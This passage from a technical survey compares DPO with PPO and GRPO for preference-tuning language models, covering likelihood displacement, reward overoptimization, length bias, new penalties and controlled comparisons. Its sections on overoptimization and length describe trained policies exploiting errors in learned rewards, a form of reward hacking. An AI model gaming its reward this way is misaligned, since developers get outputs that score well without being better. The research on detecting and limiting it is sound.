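A softmax keeps the divergence finite, but this hardly helps DPO's bound, because $C$ can be as large as $10^{30}$ if the reference model gives a response a probability of $10^{-30}$. RLHF's guarantee can also be weak. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy may make a response up to 485 million times as likely as it was under the reference model. Song and colleagues acknowledge that errors can be amplified exponentially even when the KL divergence is bounded.

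It is also unclear whether DPO would arrive at the bad solution, as *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* points out. In that paper's own counterexample, DPO goes wrong even with full coverage. DPO would not arrive at the bad solution in the simple case where every response has its own raw score, all scores start out equal, and training takes plain gradient steps. Each step raises the preferred response's score by as much as it lowers the rejected one's, and leaves all others unchanged. The average score in the data stays constant while the scores spread out, which can only increase the sum of their exponentials. The unseen responses therefore never gain probability as a group.

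Yet Song and colleagues report a simulation in which the 500 responses shared no features and comparisons covered only half of them, and the unseen half still gained. Something else in the set-up must be responsible. The loss is consistent with both outcomes, so which one occurs depends on the network's structure, its starting point and the optimizer. This limits what we can predict about an actual training run from theorems about the loss's minimizers.

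### Overoptimization in both designs

Explicit rewards also have a problem with unfamiliar responses, because the second stage optimizes for high scores and can produce text that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model, using either PPO or best-of-N sampling.

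The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the learned score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple formulas fit the gold score:

$$d\,(a-b\log d)\;\text{ for PPO}\qquad\text{and}\qquad d\,(a-b\,d)\;\text{ for best-of-N}.$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A KL penalty made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run early, but didn't improve the gold score attainable at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

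Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it has no separate score to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a method whose loss stops falling once the reward difference reaches a fixed margin. They trained each combination of model size and method with seven values of $\beta$, which produced different KL divergences. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

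As the divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell. With small values of $\beta$, which let the policy move far, the best results came after only 25% of the first pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and deteriorated almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model deteriorated less, and with IPO it deteriorated little or not at all. The formula for PPO also fit these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, though a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well.

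The similar curves don't establish that the two designs are equally fragile. The studies used different models, tasks and standards of quality. Gao and colleagues also caution against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods, since PPO needed a much larger divergence than best-of-N sampling for the same gain. A fair test would require training both designs on the same comparisons and judging them with the same gold reward.

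In both designs, the quantity that training improves does not show when further training starts to make responses worse. Under PPO, the learned score keeps rising even after that point. Under DPO, the loss and the implicit reward's ranking accuracy had little relation to the win rate. Developers have to judge fresh samples by some other standard to know when to stop.

### Length

Length is easy to exploit when the reward is a sum over tokens, because small gains per token add up. If training makes each token in a certain style 2% more likely than under the reference model, adding 100 such tokens to a response raises its probability relative to the reference model by another factor of about 7. According to Rafailov and colleagues, Park et al. (2024) found that DPO models wrote increasingly long responses during training, but that their win rates did not rise after a certain point.

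Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in log-ratios could be explained by response length. For samples from the trained policies, the share was largest in the smallest model and in runs that stayed close to the reference model. They suggest that a model relies more on simple features when it has little capacity or is kept close to the reference model.

However, part of that correlation between length and log-ratio would exist even if the policy learned nothing about length. The expected log-ratio of the next token on a policy's own samples is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so longer samples tend to accumulate larger log-ratios. The increase in response length that Park et al. observed is better evidence of exploitation.

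Xiao and colleagues describe policies that exploit length and style under both explicit and implicit rewards. Under DPO, the length correction that Park et al. proposed didn't stop overoptimization. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model still deteriorated at high KL divergence, and at low divergence it did worse than without the correction.

### Adding a likelihood or KL term

The simplest repair is to add a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, which penalizes the policy when good responses become less likely. In the refusal experiment, this prevented the drop in refusal rates, but filtering the pairs raised the rates further. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proves that a version using the reference model's responses can still overoptimize. Existing guarantees for that version assume that the set of available policies is convex, which is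 not true of neural networks.

Another option is to restore the part of RLHF that DPO leaves out. Song and colleagues keep the DPO loss but also sample from the current policy and penalize the log-ratio of those samples. Their method, Hybrid Preference Optimization, needs no labels for the samples and no reward model. (It is unrelated to Yuan and colleagues' method with the same abbreviation.) They tested it on summaries:

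| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Hybrid | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Hybrid | 50.5% | 49.0 |

This is good evidence that DPO's drift outside the data lowers quality, because the extra term adds no information about preferences. The win rates are still below PPO's, so drift doesn't explain the whole difference.

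### Changing the penalty

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty itself is too weak and combine it with a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the average ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ instead of its logarithm. With $z$ for that ratio, the same derivation as for DPO gives the implicit reward

$$\beta\,(z+\log z)\qquad\text{in place of}\qquad\beta\log z.$$

Under the combined penalty, the reward needed to make a response much more likely grows in proportion to $z$. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, a response can become at most about 11 times as likely, apart from a constant factor, compared with about 22,000 times under the KL penalty alone.

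Unlike DPO, the resulting method, chi-squared preference optimization, is guaranteed to learn a policy nearly as good as any policy the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies poorly. The guarantee assumes that the network can represent the optimal policy, and its error bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) identifies another flaw in the KL penalty. It shows that the DPO loss also follows from a second objective, which penalizes changes only for responses in the data. The penalty for such a response is proportional to $z\log z$, where $z$ is its new probability divided by its original probability, and is lowest at $z=0.37$. The policy can therefore reduce its penalty by lowering the responses in the data to 37% of their original probability, and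 it can move the rest to an unseen response without penalty. If some unseen response has at least as high a reward, every optimal policy lowers the responses in the data at least that far.

The corresponding minimum for the chi-squared method is at $z=0.57$. Pipano and colleagues propose a penalty proportional to $(\log z)^2$, whose minimum is at $z=1$, so lowering a response's probability brings no such benefit. They prove that a minimum at 1 or above is necessary to rule out this kind of displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

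The implicit reward in SquaredPO is $\beta(\log z)/z$, where $z$ is the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. This reward peaks when $z$ is about 2.7 and declines beyond that, whereas DPO's implicit reward keeps rising with the response's probability.

They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries for four passes through the data. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with those of the model before training:

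| Passes | DPO | Chi-squared | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

Under DPO, 99.6% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. Preferred responses still became less likely on average under SquaredPO, but by much less than under DPO.

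The table gives little reason to prefer either repair for a short run. After one pass, the three methods were within about a point of each other and also scored almost the same on AlpacaEval 2. SquaredPO's best result, after four passes, was no better than DPO's after one, so stopping DPO early worked as well as changing its penalty in this experiment. However, the experiment used standard DPO settings, including a $\beta$ of only 0.01, and none of the methods improved much on the starting model. A task with more to gain from longer training would better test whether the new penalties let a policy learn more before it deteriorates.

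## What comparisons of DPO and PPO show

DPO fits an implicit reward, learns from responses collected before training and minimizes a classification loss on pairs. PPO uses an explicit reward, learns from responses the current policy generates during training and follows a policy gradient. Comparisons of the two therefore usually change the form of the reward, the source of the responses and the optimizer all at once. If PPO performs better, the comparison does not show whether the coupling of policy and reward contributed.

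Studies since 2024 have varied these factors in different combinations. Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on dialogue and programming, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared them on eleven benchmarks. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) kept the loss fixed and changed where the responses came from. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) included a version of DPO that trains on fresh samples.

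More recent work often replaces PPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage as its score minus the group's average, so it needs no value network. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with several versions of DPO.

The table shows what differs between the two sides of each comparison. The last row is Lin and colleagues' test of iterative DPO with labels from each kind of reward.

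| Comparison | Form of the reward | Source of responses | Loss and optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, DPO and PPO on dialogue | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| Xu and colleagues, iterative DPO and PPO on code | Same | Differs | Differs |
| Ivison and colleagues, DPO and PPO | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| Tang and colleagues, offline and online IPO | Differs | Differs | Same |
| Tajwar and colleagues, online DPO and PPO | Same | Same | Differs |
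| Lanchantin and colleagues, offline and online DPO | Same | Differs | Same |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO and GRPO | Same | Same | Differs |
| Lin and colleagues, implicit and explicit labels | Differs | Nearly the same | Same |

"Same" in the second column means that an explicit reward model or an automatic checker evaluates the responses on both sides of the comparison. Online DPO with such labels is the most useful for separating the factors, because it keeps DPO's loss but takes its labels from outside the policy. Some coupling remains because the policy still has to fit its own log-ratios to the labels, but those log-ratios no longer determine which of two new responses is labeled better.

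### Early results on dialogue and code

The first results favoured DPO. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarization test, judged by GPT-4, DPO had a win rate of about 61% and PPO had 57% (*Large Language Models*, 2026). Xu and colleagues wondered why PPO did poorly in academic tests when developers had used it for products such as ChatGPT, and looked for settings that would improve it.

On the Anthropic dialogues, they trained Llama 2 7B with each method and scored the results with a reward model not used in training. DPO scored 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. Iterative DPO, whose labels came from a learned reward model, closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. When GPT-4 compared answers directly, it preferred PPO's to DPO's in 42% of cases, preferred DPO's in 30%, and called the rest ties. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% of comparisons and lost 28%.

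The results on PKU-SafeRLHF are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues labelled the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. After PPO, 99.5% of the policy's responses were safe, compared with 55.4% after DPO from the same starting model and 99.9% after four rounds of iterative DPO. PPO's policy was also much more helpful than either DPO policy. However, the plain DPO run in this comparison excluded all pairs of two safe responses, the only pairs labelled for helpfulness. After extra fine-tuning on safe responses, including those pairs raised DPO's helpfulness score from −2.86 to 2.46 but lowered its share of safe responses from 95.8% to 80.8%. PPO still did better on both measures after the same fine-tuning, with a helpfulness score of 4.47 and 99.6% safe responses.

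PPO's clearest advantage was in competitive programming. The results below are for Code Llama 34B. The APPS figures are the share of problems that at least one of five programs solved. For CodeContests, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten of those that passed the public tests.

| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
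| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO | – | – | – | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO, original settings | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | – |
| PPO, improved settings | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

On APPS, programs from iterative DPO and PPO were both scored with test cases, so a less accurate reward can't explain the results. But the two methods trained on different programs. For iterative DPO, the starting model wrote five programs for each problem, and if none of them worked, Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response. On hard problems, many pairs therefore contrasted a dataset solution with a failed program from the model, and DPO could reduce its loss by learning to tell the two styles apart. PPO trained only on programs that the current policy had written.

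On CodeContests, both programs in each of DPO's training pairs came from the dataset, and the trained policy produced many meaningless snippets. Xu and colleagues' theorem allows this kind of drift outside the data.

The two PPO rows differ by three changes. Advantage normalization, which puts the advantages in each batch on a common scale, raised the result on introductory problems from 18.0% to 38.1%. Larger batches then raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. With the original settings, PPO would have lost to iterative DPO at all three levels of difficulty, and the study would have supported the opposite conclusion about code. On dialogue, the same changes raised PPO's score only from 0.706 to 0.718.

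Model size also mattered. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory problems, slightly fewer than supervised fine-tuning alone (30.0%).

### The same preference data on eleven benchmarks

Ivison and colleagues controlled the data more carefully. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model that had already learned to follow instructions. For each of five preference datasets, they trained one policy with DPO and another with PPO, using an explicit reward model that they had fitted to the same pairs. The figures are averages over eleven benchmarks, on which the starting model scored 56.8:

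| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, but by only 0.7 points on average. The choice of data mattered far more, since with DPO alone the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

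PPO and DPO differed more on some skills than on the overall average. PPO was 2.9 points better at coding and 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. It also led by 2.3 points on safety, but only because of Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, DPO was slightly safer on average. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO policies were much more likely to write out their reasoning on math problems, which may explain some of PPO's 1.3-point lead in reasoning.

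They then tested how much a better explicit reward model would improve the policy. Increasing the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised the average score of best-of-16 sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of 16 responses, from 56.9 to 61.1. The PPO policy's average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of the policy's gain came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. Another 13-billion-parameter reward model, trained on a mixture of datasets, scored 79.8 on RewardBench, compared with 61.0 for the first 13-billion-parameter model, but its policy did slightly worse, with an average of 61.6.

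An implicit reward has to be the same size as its policy, so DPO can't use a 70-billion-parameter reward for a 13-billion-parameter policy. In this study, that restriction lowered scores by 0.6 points, and in a similar test with Llama 3 8B, by 0.9 points. The results suggest that even a large difference in how well two rewards rank responses may have little effect on average benchmark scores, so the lower ranking accuracy of implicit rewards need not produce a much worse policy.

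A separate reward model also lets developers train on prompts for which they have no labelled responses. With prompts from GSM8K's training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, PPO raised the policy's accuracy on GSM8K from 46% to 62%. This worked only for a narrow goal, as adding math and coding prompts to the general mix lowered the 13-billion-parameter policy's average score from 62.8 to 62.4 and the Llama 3 policy's from 65.8 to 58.9.

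### Keeping the loss the same

Tang and colleagues used IPO's quadratic loss throughout to keep differences between optimizers out of the comparison. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled the pairs in four public datasets in place of human judges. In the offline runs, a 770-million-parameter policy trained directly on these pairs. In the online runs, a smaller preference model trained on the same pairs and then labelled fresh samples from the policy, so it added no information about preferences beyond what was available to the offline policy.

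Online training still generally had the higher win rate at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The lead was clearest on summarization and helpfulness. Better tuning doesn't explain the lead, because Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs.

These runs differ in both the form of the reward and the source of the responses, but another experiment keeps the reward the same. Tang and colleagues saved every pair of responses from an online run, with its label from an explicit preference model, and trained a new policy on these pairs in random order. The new policy did little better than ordinary offline training on three of the four datasets, but it came close to the online policy on Chatbot Arena.

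The order of the pairs seems to matter because each pair in an online run compares responses that the policy is likely to give at that moment. If the main benefit of online training were that an explicit model had judged a wide range of responses, shuffling the pairs should have done little harm. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the samples can be slightly out of date. With larger policies of up to 11 billion parameters, training on the shuffled pairs came closer to online training on two of the three tasks that Tang and colleagues tested.

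Using better responses in offline training did not make up for the lack of fresh ones. Tang and colleagues generated both responses in each pair with a fully trained online policy and labeled the pairs with the 11-billion-parameter model. Offline training on these pairs barely improved the starting model. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model.

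They also checked whether offline policies did worse because their implicit rewards were less accurate. The explicit preference model ranked 70% to 90% of its training pairs correctly, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. The preference model reads both responses together, so these figures aren't directly comparable. Among the offline runs, a more accurate implicit reward rarely came with a higher win rate. The online policies wrote better responses even though their implicit rewards ranked the original pairs no better than chance.

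### When fresh samples matter

Tajwar and colleagues found a condition under which the source of the responses makes little difference. They began with a toy task that had ten-token responses and a known true reward, so no reward model could introduce errors. IPO learned faster and reached a higher reward with fresh samples than with a fixed dataset, which shows that fresh samples can help even when the reward is perfect.

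They then trained language models on artificial preferences about length, using a learned reward model. In one task, shorter responses were always better, so the reference model rarely produced the best responses. Online DPO beat both offline DPO and PPO on this task. In another task, the best length was the average length in the dataset, about 203 tokens, which the reference model already produced often. All the methods performed about equally well on this task.

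PPO lost to online DPO in the first task, where both methods used fresh samples and a learned reward model. This shows that a policy gradient isn't always the better way to optimize an explicit reward. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that DPO's direct contrast between two responses gives a stronger and less noisy signal, though they don't expect DPO to win in every case.

### Online DPO and GRPO

Lanchantin and colleagues ran the most direct test of DPO's loss on a modern model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on math problems, where an automatic checker compared each answer with the known solution, and on ordinary user requests, where an explicit reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses. DPO used these judgements to form preference pairs, and GRPO used them as rewards.

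The runs differed in how often the model that wrote the responses received the latest weights. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the responses. In online DPO, that model received the latest weights after every step, and in semi-online DPO after every 5, 10 or 100 steps. The math figures are accuracies. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-corrected win rates judged by GPT-4, and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard.

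| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
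| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Offline DPO fell well behind, but online DPO matched GRPO on math. On user requests, online DPO did better on AlpacaEval 2, while GRPO did better on Arena-Hard. Updating the sampling model every 100 steps was enough for math. *Humanline* (2025) compared GRPO with online versions of DPO and a related method called KTO, and likewise found that sampling about once every 32 steps did no harm.

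Lanchantin and colleagues also tried adding a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO's loss, the usual remedy for likelihood displacement. This did not help on math, because the preferred responses lost hardly any probability in the online and semi-online runs. Training on fresh samples may therefore prevent much of the displacement that occurs with fixed pairs.

The gap between offline and online DPO doesn't measure the effect of coupling. Athene-RM-8B and the checker evaluated responses that weren't in the offline data, which added information. An explicit reward model trained only on the offline pairs would have lacked this information too. Some runs also updated the reference model along with the sampling model, so the source of the responses wasn't always the only difference.

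### Why the two losses behave alike

A short calculation in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) helps explain why online DPO and GRPO perform so similarly. Suppose each response is either right or wrong, and a group of $K$ responses contains $m$ right ones and $n$ wrong ones. Write $s(y)$ for the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is the direction in which to move the weights to make $y$ more likely. If GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores and applies no clipping, its step is

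$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\,\big(\bar s_{\text{right}}-\bar s_{\text{wrong}}\big),$$

where the bars denote averages over the right and wrong responses. DPO's step for one right response $y_w$ and one wrong response $y_l$ is

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_l)-\hat r_\theta(y_w)\big)\,\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big).$$

Both steps make right responses more likely relative to wrong ones, and they differ only in their weights. GRPO's weight depends on how many responses in the group are right. In a group of eight, it is 0.50 if four are right and 0.33 if only one is. DPO's weight depends on the policy's implicit reward, so it can become small while the policy still gives many wrong answers. The coupling therefore still affects how much weight online DPO gives each pair, although it no longer affects which response is labeled "preferred".

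*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) reaches a similar result for whole training runs. It compares online DPO with a method that refits an explicit reward to all comparisons so far and then computes the optimal policy for that reward. The two methods produce the same policy in every round if they use the same data, corresponding sets of rewards and policies, and exact optimization. This extends the equivalence that Swamy and colleagues proved for fixed datasets.

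### Where the methods still differ

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared training methods on Qwen 2.5 models using a common code base. The preference pairs for DPO came from the models' own answers to GSM8K problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO reached 58.0% on GSM8K, compared with 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning and 49.1% for offline DPO. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO scored slightly higher than GRPO, 34.0% to 32.5%. Li did not run GRPO on the larger models.

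The large gap at 1.5 billion parameters disappeared on MATH, a set of competition problems, where all five methods scored within 0.54 points of each other. Li's explanation is that training on GSM8K taught the models to present answers in the form that its scoring requires, which had little effect on harder problems. If so, the 8.9-point gap is weak evidence of how well either method teaches reasoning.

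Li also compared DPO's original loss with 19 variants and found none significantly better. This agrees with other evidence that the form of the loss matters less than the data. Li sees GRPO's lead over DPO as partly contradicting theories that the two are equivalent. But their gradients are equivalent for samples from the same policy, and Li's DPO runs used fixed pairs.

Reinforcement learning does worse than DPO when the policy almost never produces the desired response. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to answer from a supplied text even when it contradicted what they had learned. DPO brought the largest gains and GRPO only small ones. The starting models rarely gave the answer in the text, so most of GRPO's groups probably contained no good response to reinforce, whereas DPO's pairs supplied one. The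 study limits its conclusion to starting models with this problem.

Fresh samples can also make results worse if they are labelled poorly. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with 0.5 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses used to train a model with 3 billion. A variant of DPO worked better offline than online because the smaller model could not reliably tell the larger model's new responses apart.

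Some differences between the methods still depend on tuning. *StatLLaMA* (2026), which adapted a small Llama model to statistics, found that GRPO's results were highly sensitive to the settings and the mix of training data, and got better results from DPO. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent succeeded on 21% of its instructions with a planner trained by DPO and 18% with one trained by GRPO.

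### What developers do in practice

Many developers use both methods, one after the other. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) trained its open models with DPO and then applied reinforcement learning to the best DPO checkpoints. The rewards came from automatic checks on math problems and on whether responses met stated constraints. *Olmo 3* (2025) follows the same order, with supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and then reinforcement learning. Lanchantin and colleagues cite *Tulu 3* (2024) as an earlier demonstration that online reinforcement learning works with rewards from automatic checks.

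In these pipelines, reinforcement learning starts from a policy that DPO has already improved and uses a different source of information, so the results don't show that it is better than DPO at learning preferences. More reinforcement learning didn't automatically help, either. After its first round of reinforcement learning, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model did worse on GSM8K and MATH than an earlier development version, and its developers added two more rounds.

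*Rufus-Air* (September 2026), an open training recipe, shows that developers also still use explicit rewards for general preferences. Its final stage is reinforcement learning against an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, with a penalty for length. This stage comes last to limit how long the policy can exploit errors in the learned reward. The recipe uses the prompts from the Anthropic dialogues but not their preference labels. A DPO run on those dialogues would learn from different judgements, so comparing it with this stage would not isolate the effect of a separate reward model.

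### How much of the gap comes from the coupling

The evidence doesn't support a single figure for how much the coupling contributes to the gap between DPO and PPO. On general benchmarks, Ivison and colleagues measured a gap of 0.7 points from all three factors combined when the reward model learned from the same pairs as DPO. The coupling's share of that gap is probably small, although one factor could have offset part of another's effect. In math and programming, the largest gaps appeared when a checker supplied the rewards. Fresh samples, additional labels and tuning can explain those gaps even if the implicit reward has no weakness.

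Comparisons of online DPO with reinforcement learning suggest that DPO's loss does little harm by itself. With similar samples and the same judge, online DPO matched GRPO on math, beat it on AlpacaEval 2 and lost to it on Arena-Hard. Any remaining harm from making the policy fit its own log-ratios wasn't large or consistent enough to show up in these results.

Lin and colleagues' test comes closest to showing how well each kind of reward evaluates new responses, because only the source of the labels differed. The form of the reward accounted for 2.7 of the 3.8 points that explicit labels added, though only for one small model on one benchmark.

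This share seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that explicit labels helped little once the samples were out of order. The two results are compatible if fresh samples and good labels depend on each other to be useful. Fresh samples bring the policy's current mistakes into training, but they help only if the labels identify those mistakes. Good labels are of little use for responses that the policy no longer gives or doesn't give yet. If so, the gap can't be divided into a separate share for each factor.

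The main drawback of the coupling may then be indirect. A developer with only a DPO policy can freely generate fresh responses but has no separate model to judge them, and the policy's implicit reward may be a poor replacement. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, no policy ranked its own samples significantly better than chance. The implicit reward did do better than chance in Swamy and colleagues' best-of-N test.

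### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A better experiment would derive both kinds of reward from the same data and use them to score the same responses. Researchers could train a DPO policy and an explicit reward model from the same fine-tuned model and the same set of comparisons. A large "gold" reward model would label the comparisons in place of people. Every later run would start from the DPO policy and keep the original fine-tuned model as the reference. The gold reward model would also score the final policies.

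Each row below changes one factor:

| Factor | One run | Other run |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the reward | Online DPO with labels from the explicit reward model | Online DPO with labels from a frozen copy of the DPO policy |
| Shared weights | Online DPO with labels from a frozen copy of the DPO policy | Online DPO with labels from the policy as it trains |
| Source of responses | Online DPO with labels from the explicit reward model | DPO on the original responses, with labels from the explicit reward model |
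| Loss and optimizer | Online DPO with labels from the explicit reward model | PPO with scores from the explicit reward model |

The frozen copy is important because an implicit reward differs from an explicit one even when it doesn't share weights with the policy being trained. If labels from the frozen copy work as well as explicit labels, but labels from the changing policy don't, the harm comes from sharing weights. If both kinds of implicit label do equally badly, the problem is using token probabilities as a reward, and a separate copy wouldn't solve it.

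*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) shows that such controls are practical for online DPO. It fixes the prompts, the starting model, how the policy generates responses and the training budget, and varies only the judge and the pair-selection method. A different model evaluates the results. The proposed experiment would add an implicit reward as one of the judges.

Xu and colleagues' results on APPS show why each run would need its own search for good settings, with several random seeds. The researchers should report KL divergence alongside the gold reward, so that a policy doesn't appear better just because it has moved further from the reference model. In the first round, both rewards could label the same pairs, and the researchers could use the gold model to check which label was right when the two differed.

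The amount of data should vary too, from about 2,000 comparisons to several hundred thousand. If the advantage of explicit labels shrinks as the data grows, developers with large datasets could safely use a policy as its own reward model. If it stays the same, collecting more comparisons won't make up for the lack of a separate reward model.

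## Designs between a shared and a separate reward

Many designs fall between DPO, whose reward is a function of the policy's probabilities, and PPO with an independent reward model. The reward can share the policy's output probabilities, its weights, only its starting checkpoint, or nothing. Sharing less makes it easier to test or correct the reward without changing the policy, but usually requires more networks and training stages.

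### A reward without a reference model

SimPO still computes the reward from the policy's probabilities but drops the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, score a response by its average log-probability per token:

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The loss is DPO's, except that it subtracts a target margin $\gamma$ from the reward difference before applying the sigmoid.

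Dividing by length matters because every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability. Suppose the preferred response has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.8, and the rejected one has 100 tokens with an average of −0.9. The totals are −160 and −90, so a reward based on totals would strongly favor the rejected response. A reward based on averages favors the preferred response, whose average is higher by 0.1. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, both in the recommended range, the reward difference is 0.2. This is below the margin of 1, so the pair still has a weight of 0.69 in the gradient.

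Meng and colleagues designed this reward to remove the mismatch between DPO's log-ratios and the likelihoods that guide generation, but it does so only for average likelihoods, which models don't sample from. Because of the length correction, a SimPO policy is also no longer the exact optimum of RLHF's KL-regularized objective for its own reward.

SimPO nevertheless did better than DPO in all four of their main settings. The "base" models had only supervised fine-tuning before preference training, while the "instruct" models were finished chat models. The figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and plain win rates on Arena-Hard:

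| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1% | 21.5% | 10.4% | 16.6% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 26.8% | 32.1% | 16.3% | 21.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2% | 22.0% | 15.9% | 23.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.3% | 44.7% | 32.6% | 33.8% |

Removing either change to the loss lowered the Mistral base model's AlpacaEval 2 result, from 21.5% to 16.8% without the margin and to 11.9%, below DPO's result, without the length correction. Increasing the margin kept raising the reward's accuracy on held-out pairs but eventually lowered the win rate.

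Later results are less favourable to SimPO. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) compared SimPO with DPO on three small models, and SimPO had the lower raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 every time. With Llama 3 8B, correcting for length put SimPO ahead, at 41.2% to DPO's 38.2%. SimPO's advantage therefore depends partly on how the benchmark treats long answers.

Without a reference model, nothing in the loss limits how far the policy moves. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, and the KL divergence stayed fairly small. They attribute this to a low learning rate and varied data, but acknowledge that a policy could in principle reach a low loss while its responses degenerate.

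### A DPO model that labels its own pairs

DPO training leaves behind a reward that can label new data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, built a method called DICE on this idea. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. The implicit reward, minus a penalty for length, scores them, and the best and worst form a new pair.
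3. The training code mixes the new pairs with pairs from the original dataset, in a proportion chosen by tuning.
4. DPO trains the policy on the mixture, with the policy from the start of the round as the new reference model.

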